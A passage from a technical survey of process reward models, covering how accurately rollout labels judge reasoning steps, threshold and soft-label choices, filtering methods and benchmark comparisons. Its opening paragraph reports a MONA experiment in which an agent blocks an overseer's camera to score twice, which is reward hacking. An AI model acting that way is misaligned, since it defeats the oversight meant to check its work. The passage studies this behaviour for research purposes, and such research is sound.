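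A small experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives some idea of how an imperfect overseer affects the agent's behaviour. It used a grid game from the MONA research in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by first blocking a camera, which lets it score twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of games, while MONA with a perfect overseer produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. The best version never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so both the low figure and the absence of cheating may mostly reflect too little training.

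## How often rollout labels misjudge a step

MONA's objection would apply even if rollout labels were never wrong. But for anyone who wants a PRM to check reasoning, the main issue is whether the labels are accurate. Researchers can measure this before training a model by comparing the labels with people's judgements of the same steps. The errors are either false positives, usually because the completer repaired a wrong step, or false negatives, because it went wrong after a correct one.

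### How extra rollouts trade one error for the other

With eight rollouts and hard labels, both errors can be common. Suppose a completer reaches the correct answer 10 per cent of the time from a wrong step, and 5 per cent of the time from a valid step on a hard problem. By the formula for hard labels, the wrong step gets a good label 57 per cent of the time, and the valid step gets a bad label 66 per cent of the time.

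| Rollouts per step | Chance of a good label for the wrong step | Chance of a bad label for the valid step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 64 | over 99% | 4% |

With hard labels, more rollouts reduce false negatives but increase false positives, until almost every step counts as good. Soft labels don't drift upwards this way, but they would still rank the wrong step above the valid one, with averages of 0.10 and 0.05. Extra rollouts would only make that ranking more certain.

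The best number of rollouts therefore depends on the mix of steps. In a hypothetical data set, a quarter of the steps are wrong, and the completer succeeds in 10 per cent of rollouts from wrong steps and half of those from valid steps. One rollout per step gives the right hard label 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy peaks at 87 per cent with five rollouts, then falls to 85 with eight and 80 with sixteen. With more rollouts, it approaches 75 per cent, the share of valid steps, because nearly every step is labelled good.

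### Checks against human judgement

*Math-Shepherd* compares labels from several completers with the team's own manual judgments of 160 steps from the GSM8K training set. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 as the completer, hard labels were 86 per cent accurate at N = 4. Accuracy fell as N rose above 4, which the team attributed to false positives.

The sample had only 160 steps, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 91 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 scored 85 per cent, too close for this test to show that it was worse. Both did better than two older methods that compare each step with a reference solution, which reached 75.6 per cent at best. High accuracy is also easier to achieve when most steps are correct. If four fifths of the 160 steps were correct, a rule that accepted every step would have scored 80 per cent.

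The team also measured the cross-entropy between the automatic and human labels. Soft labels moved steadily closer to the human labels as N grew, but hard labels did not. Part of this improvement must come from reduced sampling noise. With few rollouts, a valid step can easily get a soft label of 0, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. But as N grows, a soft label approaches the completer's success rate, which can fall between 0 and 1, while the human label is always 0 or 1.

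Larger completers and better training data both produced labels closer to the human ones. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on the original GSM8K training set, on the same set without the questions behind the 160 steps, and on the augmented set MetaMATH. The labels were markedly worse when the model had not seen those questions. The 86 per cent figure comes from a completer that had trained on versions of them. It is also not the accuracy of the *Math-Shepherd* data set, whose labels came from the smaller LLemma-7B with eight rollouts.

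Grade-school problems also suit the method because their solutions are short. A completer that starts from a correct step has few chances to go wrong, so false negatives are rare. Competition problems are harder to finish from a valid step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that hard labels were only 61.0 to 66.5 per cent accurate across seven completers on the human-labelled test steps of PRM800K, which come from MATH problems. *Athena* (2025), a paper on PRMs for problems with images, reports higher accuracy on 50 PRM800K problems, with 78.2 per cent for a weak completer and 83.4 per cent for a strong one. The two papers used different samples and completers, so it is hard to say which result is more typical, but both are below 86 per cent.

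A stricter test is whether rollouts find the exact step where a solution first goes wrong. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to problems of widely varying difficulty, in which people have marked the first error. With eight rollouts per step, the labels were wrong for 56.2 per cent of solutions when Llama-3.1-8B was the completer and for 51.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Many of the wrong labels placed the error close to the correct step. On problems that the completer usually solved, the labels tended to place the error slightly too late, because the completer could repair the first mistake but not the ones that followed.

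*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses rollout labels outside mathematics, for reasoning about software tests that reveal bugs. Human reviewers inspected 450 of the labels and corrected 46, about 10 per cent. They were correcting existing labels rather than judging the steps afresh, so they may have been more inclined to agree with the labels.

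### Thresholds and soft labels

One way to reduce false positives is to require more than one successful rollout. The next table shows the effect on a wrong step that the completer repairs 10 per cent of the time and on a valid step from which it succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

| Successes required out of 8 | Chance of a good label for the wrong step | Chance of a bad label for the valid step |
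|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 2 | 19% | 26% |
| 4 | under 1% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues labelled steps by their share of successful rollouts, and tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million training examples. Higher thresholds produced PRMs that were worse at both choosing answers and locating errors. The best rule was to label a step wrong only if all eight rollouts failed. False negatives (valid steps labelled wrong) probably did more harm than false positives in this experiment. Valid steps usually outnumber wrong ones, and the team deleted everything after the first step labelled wrong, so each false negative could also remove the valid steps that followed it.

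This rule is the least like an estimate of value, because it records only whether the completer ever succeeded, not how often. That suits Zhang and colleagues, who want a PRM to judge correctness. A valid step may have a success rate of 0.3 on a hard problem and 0.95 on an easy one, so a PRM trained to predict these rates partly learns how hard the problems are. Zhang and colleagues add that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of the rate.

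The evidence against soft labels is weaker than the argument against them. Hard labels outperformed soft labels only on the filtered data, the half of the three million examples on which a model judge agreed with the rollouts. The filter used the rule for hard labels to find the rollouts' first error. It therefore checked the hard labels but not the fractions that soft labels assign to earlier steps, which gave hard labels an advantage in the comparison.

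Sun, Du and colleagues found that higher thresholds can work if they depend on the problem. They accept a step only if the completer's success rate after it is more than half the rate at the start. When they compared rollouts with human labels, some steps that people had rejected still had successful rollouts, and almost any threshold on this ratio separated right steps from wrong ones better than the "at least one" rule. Suppose a completer solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. A step then needs a success rate above 5 per cent on the hard problem and above 45 per cent on the easy one. A fixed threshold of four successes in eight would reject most valid steps on the hard problem.

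Estimating the ratio takes many rollouts when success is rare. Sun, Du and colleagues start with 16 rollouts from the bare problem and add more until over 10 succeed. For a problem solved 10 per cent of the time, this would take about 110 rollouts on average. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* instead compares each step's success rate with that of the step before it. Results got worse when a step had to raise the success rate by a tenth to count as good, probably because this excluded useful steps that merely kept the solution on course.

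Li and colleagues kept the rule that labels a step good if at least one rollout succeeds, but they selected training solutions more carefully. Many of their steps got good labels after only a few of 16 rollouts succeeded, and they suspected that many of these labels were false positives. Training worked better on solutions that combined clear errors with steps from which the completer reliably reached the correct answer than on a random sample of the same size.

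### What more computation can fix

A soft label can differ from a human judgement because eight rollouts are a small sample, or because the success rate itself differs from correctness. Let $z$ be 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the completer's true success rate. The expected squared error of the soft label is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y^{\text{soft}}-z)^2\big] = \underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(p-z)^2}_{\text{gap between value and correctness}}.$$

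Using ten times as many rollouts cuts the sampling noise to a tenth but leaves the gap unchanged. For a valid step with $p = 0.3$ and eight rollouts, the noise is 0.026 and the gap is 0.49, so unlimited rollouts would remove only about 5 per cent of the error. For a wrong step with $p = 0.1$ and eight rollouts, the noise is 0.011 and the gap is 0.010, so unlimited rollouts would remove about half of the error.

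Several methods reduce the noise with less computation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, proved that no unbiased estimate based on the same rollouts can be more precise than their average. They therefore add the next step's rollouts. The value of a partial solution equals the average value of the states that might follow it, so a suitable weighted average of the two steps' success rates remains unbiased. In a simulation, this made eight rollouts about as precise as ten. They conclude that the error in rollout labels comes from variance and not from bias. This is true if the labels are meant to estimate value, but if they are meant to estimate correctness, the difference between a step's value and its correctness is a bias.

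Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, vary the number of rollouts per step instead. They start with six, group them by length and by the model's confidence, and sample more from the groups whose success rate is least certain, up to a limit of 32. Steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. This is efficient for soft labels, which the team used. Under the "at least one" rule, it would give too few rollouts to valid steps that rarely succeed. A valid step with a 5 per cent success rate would be labelled bad 70 per cent of the time after seven rollouts.

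A PRM can also account for sample size. One success in two rollouts and eight in sixteen give the same soft label, 0.5, although sixteen rollouts are much better evidence. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains the PRM on the numbers of successes and attempts, so that it is less likely to fit chance variation. Like the other two methods, this method improves the estimate of value and assumes value is the right thing to estimate.

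### Repairs that aim at correctness

Narrowing the gap requires other evidence about the step. Zhang and colleagues' consensus filtering gets this evidence from a model judge. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, about 40 per cent of 860,000 solutions passed the filter.

The method relies on the judge and the completer making different mistakes. If each is right about 80 per cent of steps and their errors are independent, both are right about 64 per cent and both are wrong about 4 per cent, so 94 per cent of the labels they agree on are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, filtering removes none of the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models for both, so some shared mistakes are likely.

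Filtering also changes the kind of supervision, because the judge evaluates the step itself, as a human labeller would, and the remaining labels no longer depend on final answers alone. Ding and colleagues argue that developers who use large judges are essentially passing on those models' ability to find errors. If a PRM trained on filtered labels checks steps well, only part of that ability can be attributed to the rollouts.

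*Athena* filters labels without a judge, keeping only the steps that a weak and a strong completer label alike. On the PRM800K sample, 94.1 per cent of those labels were correct. Independent errors would have given 94.7 per cent, so the two completers seem to make largely different mistakes. But the filter achieves this accuracy by leaving out difficult cases. It would discard both lines from the earlier comparison of correctness and value, the valid one about $2^{22}+1$ and the false sum of 78, because the weak and strong completers disagreed about each. It would also keep a wrong step labelled as correct whenever both completers repair the mistake.

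Ding and colleagues tried to clean the labels using only the completer's success rate on each problem, measured over many sampled solutions, which they call its self-confidence. On problems with low self-confidence, the labels often placed the first error too early, as one would expect from false negatives. Their method, SCAN, therefore avoids low-confidence problems. On high-confidence problems, it accepts every step of a solution with a correct answer and runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers.

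It then adjusts the labels near the apparent error. Suppose the completer solves a problem 80 per cent of the time, and in one failed solution, step 6 is the first step from which all eight rollouts fail. Steps 1 to 3 get a label of 1. Steps 4 and 5 are suspect because they are close to the failure, so each gets its success rate divided by 0.8, up to a maximum of 1. If six of eight rollouts succeed from step 4 and two from step 5, the labels are 0.94 and 0.31. Dividing by the starting success rate is meant to make labels from strong and weak completers comparable.

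On ProcessBench, SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2 to 19.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8 to 29.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Producing its data took 6 per cent of the computation used in ordinary rollout labelling. Much of the improvement may come from avoiding problems that are hard for the completer, which leaves few hard steps in the data. SCAN also treats the reasoning behind a correct answer to an easy problem as correct, so, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect wrong steps in solutions with correct answers.

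*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a model judge to check each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step under review. If the judge finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for the step under review. One of the paper's examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution finds the factors 3, 7 and 481, then treats 481 as prime. A rollout that later factors 481 as 13 × 37 can still reach the correct answer, 40, but it now counts as a failure for the step that treated 481 as prime.

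The method depends on the completer's text explicitly correcting the mistake. In the example with the false sum of 78, the strong completer wrote "68 ÷ 4 = 17" without noting the error, and a judge checking for explicit corrections could miss the change. False negatives need a different fix, because a later failure is no evidence about an earlier step. The paper trains a PRM on the corrected labels, then uses it to score the same data. Where a score differs from the label by more than 0.3, the score replaces the label. Two more rounds follow, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. This assumes that a large difference usually comes from a wrong label rather than an error by the PRM. The assumption is reasonable for scattered errors, but if completers regularly fail after a certain kind of valid step, the PRM may learn to give that kind of step low scores, which would leave the wrong labels in place.

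### Whether stronger completers help

A stronger completer succeeds more often from valid steps, which narrows the gap between value and correctness, but it also recovers from more wrong steps, which widens the gap. The table gives invented success rates for three completers and assumes eight rollouts, hard labels and a data set in which a quarter of the steps are wrong.

| Completer | Success after a valid step | Success after a wrong step | Share of labels that are wrong |
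|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 34% |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Strong | 95% | 60% | 25% |

The weak completer's errors are nearly all false negatives, while the strong completer's are all false positives. The strong completer labels almost every step good, so its hard labels contain almost no information. Soft labels would still distinguish 0.95 from 0.60, but that difference also shrinks as the completer gets better at repairing errors.

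Experiments have given mixed results, as one would expect if both effects are at work. Larger completers did better in *Math-Shepherd*, as did the stronger completer in *Athena*, but *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found no clear benefit from size. The next table gives the percentage of hard labels on PRM800K that were accurate for that paper's five instruction-tuned completers from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after a judge discounted the repairs.

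| Completer | Original labels | Corrected by a 7B judge | Corrected by a 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 1.5B | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Math, 7B | 66.5 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
| General, 7B | 61.0 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| General, 14B | 61.0 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| General, 32B | 63.1 | 66.7 | 67.2 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model did as well as one almost five times its size. Discounting repairs made every completer's labels more accurate, so false positives had caused some of the errors, but even the best labels were wrong for 29 per cent of steps. The 32-billion-parameter model had the least accurate labels after this correction. It may have repaired more mistakes without mentioning them, though the paper does not test this.

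Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem, just as a useful prover can be neither too strong nor too weak. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 95.6 per cent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. Developers with better completers will therefore need harder problems with reference answers. Even a well-matched completer is matched to the problem as a whole, not to each step. The same completer may have to label both an addition error that any completer would repair and a valid idea that few could use, since a long olympiad solution can contain both.

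## Whether the trained models check steps or predict the answer

A reward model can be more accurate than its training labels. If the wrong labels are scattered among similar steps, training averages over them, and the model scores those steps by what is usually true of them. A PRM trained on noisy rollout labels might therefore still check steps. Or it might only estimate how likely the completer is to reach the right answer, which is what Ding and colleagues think this training teaches it to do.

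### An outcome model that agreed with people

Some of the best evidence for step checking comes from a model trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model (ORM) to predict, at each step of a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. They then compared its predictions with human step labels and with outcome labels on 913 steps from held-out GSM8K solutions. The ORM agreed with the step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77 per cent of the time.

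Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing. They also point to trace error, the share of solutions with correct answers that contain a reasoning mistake. Choosing solutions by ORM score instead of majority voting cut trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. A model that judged only the answer could not have lowered it this way, because every solution counted has a correct answer. The human-labelled PRM reached 3.5 per cent, but its training had started from the ORM's weights.

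Part of the gap between 85 and 77 per cent can be explained without step checking. In the failed cookie solution, the first line ("8 dozen cookies") is correct, but its outcome label is 0 because the solution ends in 5. A model that only predicted success would give this line about 0.80, which matches the person's label but not the outcome label. That can't happen on the last line, where the two labels differ only if the answer is right and some step is wrong. Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern on last lines alone, which is better evidence of step checking. However, they had only 162 solutions, and probably few of them had a right answer and a wrong step.

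They warn that the result may be specific to this type of problem. It may depend on how hard the answer is to compute without the written steps, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers.

### A test of finding the first error

Solutions with correct answers contain wrong steps much more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics checked solutions by twelve open models. Of those with correct answers, 3.5 per cent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. The last two are collections of mostly olympiad-level problems.

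In the benchmark, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark covers only the first error because it is often unclear whether later steps count as wrong. Up to five experts judged each solution, and at least three had to agree. The team discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed, so the benchmark may leave out some of the hardest cases.

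Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which a model names the exact first error, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that accepts every solution has $a = 0$ and scores 0, even though it is right about all the sound ones.

### Four sources of training labels

Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen group, used this benchmark to compare PRMs trained on different labels. Every PRM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The judge in the table was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that labelled the same solutions as the team's own rollouts did. In the best-of-8 test, each PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem in seven other benchmarks, and the table gives the average percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

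| Source of labels | Training solutions | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (team's own) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

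The PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels scored best on grade-school problems, where a completer that starts from a sound step nearly always reaches the correct answer. On olympiad problems, it scored less than half as high as the PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems.

The two rollout-labelled PRMs failed in opposite ways. On Omni-MATH, the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95.0 per cent of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.0 per cent of the flawed ones. The one trained on the team's own rollouts accepted only 41.3 per cent of the sound solutions on OlympiadBench. The formula for hard labels may explain these false alarms. With eight rollouts, an expected label of 0.5 corresponds to a success rate of about 8 per cent per rollout. A completer may well succeed less often than that from a sound step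 on an olympiad problem, and a PRM that has learned this will mark the step as wrong if the cut-off is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues take the gain from 28.9 to 40.1 as a sign that more rollout data helps, but the two data sets also came from different models and problems. The team had earlier trained a PRM on a much larger data set of its own, with six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. That PRM scored 40.2.

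### Right answers by wrong reasoning

In best-of-8, the PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels did best, and the one trained on human labels came third. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In the earlier problem of averaging 12, 15, 18 and 23, suppose one solution writes the sum as 78, then uses 68 without noting the correction and answers 17. Another adds correctly but divides 68 by 4 to get 18. A PRM that checks steps finds one mistake in each and has little basis for ranking one above the other, while a PRM that predicts the answer picks the first, which best-of-8 counts as a success.

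In the reversal, rollout labels beat human labels by only one percentage point, and about two thirds of that lead comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. All four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which got 66.2 per cent. The explanation therefore rests more on a direct test on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer and at least one wrong step. The percentages are averages over the four problem sets.

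| PRM | Share of errors found | Solutions, out of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, *Math-Shepherd* data | 3.8% | 19 |
| 7B, PRM800K | 38.2% | 174 |
| 7B, after consensus filtering | 53.9% | 290 |
| 72B, after consensus filtering | 58.1% | 342 |

The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data missed nearly all of these errors, as expected of a predictor of final answers, because the answers were right. Uesato and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K. Only seven of the 521 solutions came from GSM8K, so the two results cover mostly different problems, and the difference is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' warning.

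Consensus filtering, which keeps only solutions where a model judge and the rollouts agree on the first error, did better than human labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the filtered data reached an average F1 of 73.5. It is hard to say how much the rollouts contributed. A PRM trained on the filtered part of the team's 860,000 solutions found errors only about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, though it used 40 per cent of the data.

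Zhang and colleagues also looked at where PRMs give their lowest score. If a solution's overall score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score largely decides the ranking. In four published PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, more than 40 per cent of the lowest scores fell on the final step, which usually states the answer. Average solution lengths in ProcessBench range from five to nine steps, so an even spread would put only 11 to 20 per cent there. Real errors don't explain the excess, since many first errors in ProcessBench come early. The share was much lower for the two filtered PRMs.

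Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning a PRM for best-of-N alone makes it behave like an ORM. The labels may have the same effect without any tuning. A rollout label in the middle of a solution is a noisy estimate, but the label on the last line records whether the final answer is correct, so a PRM can learn to give low scores most reliably there.

### Combining the step scores

Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring a whole solution by its last step's score if the step scores are values, and by the product or minimum of the step scores if they are probabilities of correctness. Their detailed results only partly support this recommendation. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy on solutions from two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The RLHFlow project trained two PRMs by *Math-Shepherd*'s method.

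| PRM | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen, *Math-Shepherd* data | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen, PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |

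For the human-labelled PRM in the bottom row, the last score was the worst choice both times, as their advice implies. For the four rollout-labelled PRMs, it was the best choice in only one of eight comparisons. One possible reason is that their earlier scores reflect some mistakes that the last score does not, which would happen if these PRMs partly check steps.

### What the comparison leaves open

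*Math-Shepherd* reported that its labels beat PRM800K, but it measured only how often each PRM chose a right answer, so this does not necessarily contradict the average F1 of 28.9 for *Math-Shepherd* and 56.5 for PRM800K. Even on *Math-Shepherd*'s measure, Zhang and colleagues did not find a lead of more than 0.1 points. In their test, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data was 0.6 points behind the one trained on PRM800K when the smaller Qwen model wrote the solutions, and 0.1 ahead when the larger one did. *Math-Shepherd*'s original lead may have arisen because its training solutions matched its test solutions more closely than PRM800K's did, an advantage that should shrink when other models write the test solutions.

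The same difference in solutions weakens the case for human labels. PRM800K differs from the rollout data in who labelled the steps, but also in its problems, the model that wrote its solutions and its concentration on convincing mistakes. It is also smaller, which should have been a disadvantage. Only the comparison between the judge and the team's own rollouts used the same solutions, and its gap was 6.4 points rather than 16.4. Even that gap is partly due to the ability of the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model that itself scored 61.2 on the benchmark.

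Published PRMs are also hard to compare because they use different base models. *Math-Shepherd*'s own PRM scored 31.5, while the Qwen model trained on its data scored 28.9.

### Later comparisons

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* removes most of these confounds by comparing PRMs that differ only in their training labels. All of them started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and were trained on the same 128,000 solutions.

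| Labels | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels from eight rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After a judge discounts repaired mistakes | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After the PRM also revises the labels | 57.4 | 75.9 |

Here, error-finding and answer selection improved together, so the reversal that Zhang and colleagues saw is not a general rule. The stage in the last row used no new judge or rollouts. It replaced labels with the PRM's own scores where the two differed strongly, and F1 rose by 13 points. The PRM must therefore have learned more about correctness than many of its labels contained, although a judge had already corrected some of those labels.

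Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the reversal again, and it was larger, in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They trained two reward models from Qwen3-4B, one on a fifth of the human-labelled PRM800K and the other on solutions in which every step was labelled with the final result. The model trained on human labels had the higher average F1, 56.6 against 37.6. But the outcome-labelled model did better in best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, with 73.9 per cent against 69.1 averaged over six solution-writing models, and in guiding beam search, with 75.2 per cent against 59.8 in one setting.

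Much of the best-of-N gap came from one of the six, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A randomly picked solution from this model was right 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for solutions chosen by the human-labelled PRM and 62.4 per cent for those chosen by the outcome-labelled model. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, but labelling in PRM800K stops at the first error, so a PRM trained on it has few labelled examples of recovery to learn from. This is a weakness of human labels, or at least of how people collected them in 2023.

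Gan and colleagues then changed how the model computes its scores. For each step $t$, their model predicts a probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a sound solution and a probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a flawed one. The probability that the solution is sound after step $t$ is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Suppose the break probabilities in the failed cookie solution are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.05, and every repair probability is 0.10. Then $p$ goes from 0.98 to 0.10 to 0.19. Training on outcomes corrects only the last value of $p$. But every solution starts out sound, so to predict a wrong answer the model has to lower $p$ at some step. The first step where $p$ falls below 0.5 counts as the error.

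With this design, training on outcome labels alone gave an average F1 of 56.2, close to the 58.3 from human labels alone. Training on both gave 65.8. With a suitable design, outcome labels can therefore teach a model to find errors about as well as a modest set of human labels. The outcome data was cleaner than usual, though, because its makers had used another reward model to filter out doubtful solutions. The design may also work for a different reason than intended, because $p_t$ typically depended only weakly on $p_{t-1}$ in the trained model. The model mostly computed each score anew from the solution.

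These outcome labels were final results, not rollouts, but other work also finds that outcome training teaches models to find some errors. Zhang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter ORM to score each partial solution and got an F1 of 38.9, higher than several published PRMs. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, reached 44.9 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on final results. The method adds two terms to the usual loss, one pulling the score at each token towards the final score and the other towards the score at the next token.

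Another of Nikulkov's models was trained on preferences between whole replies. It scored a reply in which a language model, asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, wrote 10 instead of 8 and then continued correctly with 13, 21 and 34. The score fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered. A good forecast can recover as correct numbers follow, but a judgment of whether the list so far is correct should not recover, because the 10 is still there.

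If errors show up as falls in value, labels based on changes in value should locate them better than labels based on the value itself. Lee and colleagues provide some support for this on PRMBench, a newer benchmark covering nine aspects of step quality. Labels that combined rollout success with their own measure, the rise in the probability of the correct answer, scored about 22 per cent higher than labels based on rollout success alone. They scored only 11 per cent higher than labels based on progress, so the progress labels must have scored higher than those based on rollout success alone.

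Some of a PRM's ability to find errors may come from the base model rather than the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a PRM without step labels or known answers by distilling a language model's judgement of where the first error is. Still, rollout labels seem to add something. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find the first error, and about 40 after training on the Qwen team's rollout labels. Part of that gain may come from the change of format, since a PRM scores each step instead of writing an answer.

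### Verifiers that write out their checks

A PRM gives its score without writing anything first. Zheng and colleagues also tested general language models that check a solution in writing before naming the first error. One problem asks for a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 such that $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. One solution to it claims that $\cos\theta = \cos(180°-\theta)$. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, tried $\theta = 30°$, found that the two sides have opposite signs and named that step as the error. The model used neither the known answer nor any continuation of the solution.

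QwQ-32B-Preview had an average F1 of 71.5, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had 87.9. Both date from 2024, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, yet no PRM in these comparisons has matched even o1-mini. The best, the 72-billion-parameter filtered PRM, had 78.3. In September 2026, the 7-billion-parameter version still found errors better than any of the new models that Gan and colleagues trained. It scored 70.5, and the best of theirs scored 65.8.

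Written checks did not always help with choosing answers. When Zhang and colleagues had QwQ mark every step and picked the solution with the largest share of steps marked correct, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.3 per cent, below majority voting. When QwQ instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent, matching the filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM.

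## Whether training on these step rewards differs from training on final answers

When a reward model chooses among finished solutions, each of its mistakes leads to at most one wrong answer. In training, the policy learns to write more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Developers run rollouts at every step in the hope that the policy will learn something it could not learn from checks of the final answer alone. Whether this is possible depends on how training turns the step labels into rewards.

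### Advantages add up to the final result

Take a solution with $H$ steps, and let $s_h$ be the problem and the text before step $h$. Let $R$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. As in the cookie problem, the advantages under any completer $\mu$ add up to the final result minus the starting value:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[V^{\mu}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_h)\big] = R - V^{\mu}(s_1), \qquad V^{\mu}(s_{H+1}) = R.$$

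Jia and colleagues prove the same for averages. If $J(\pi)$ is the average final result of a policy $\pi$, its average total of advantages is $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy that earns the most advantage also gets the most answers right, which is the goal of training on final answers.

The completer may be too weak to finish any partial solution correctly. In that case, every step has an advantage of zero except the last, whose advantage is $R$, the ordinary reward for a final answer.

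### The same direction on average

Two rewards with the same best policy could still lead training along different paths. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each step according to the credit $c_h$ that the step receives, and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h} c_h\,\nabla \log \pi(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

In the failed cookie solution, the policy treats a dozen as ten in the second line. The value is 0.70 at the start, 0.80 after the first line, 0.05 after the second and 0 after the third. The table shows the credit each line receives under three rules when the policy is its own completer.

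| Line of the failed solution | Final result minus starting value | This advantage and all later ones | This advantage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies" | −0.70 | −0.70 | +0.10 |
| "8 × 10 = 80 cookies" | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| "80 ÷ 16 = 5 each" | −0.70 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

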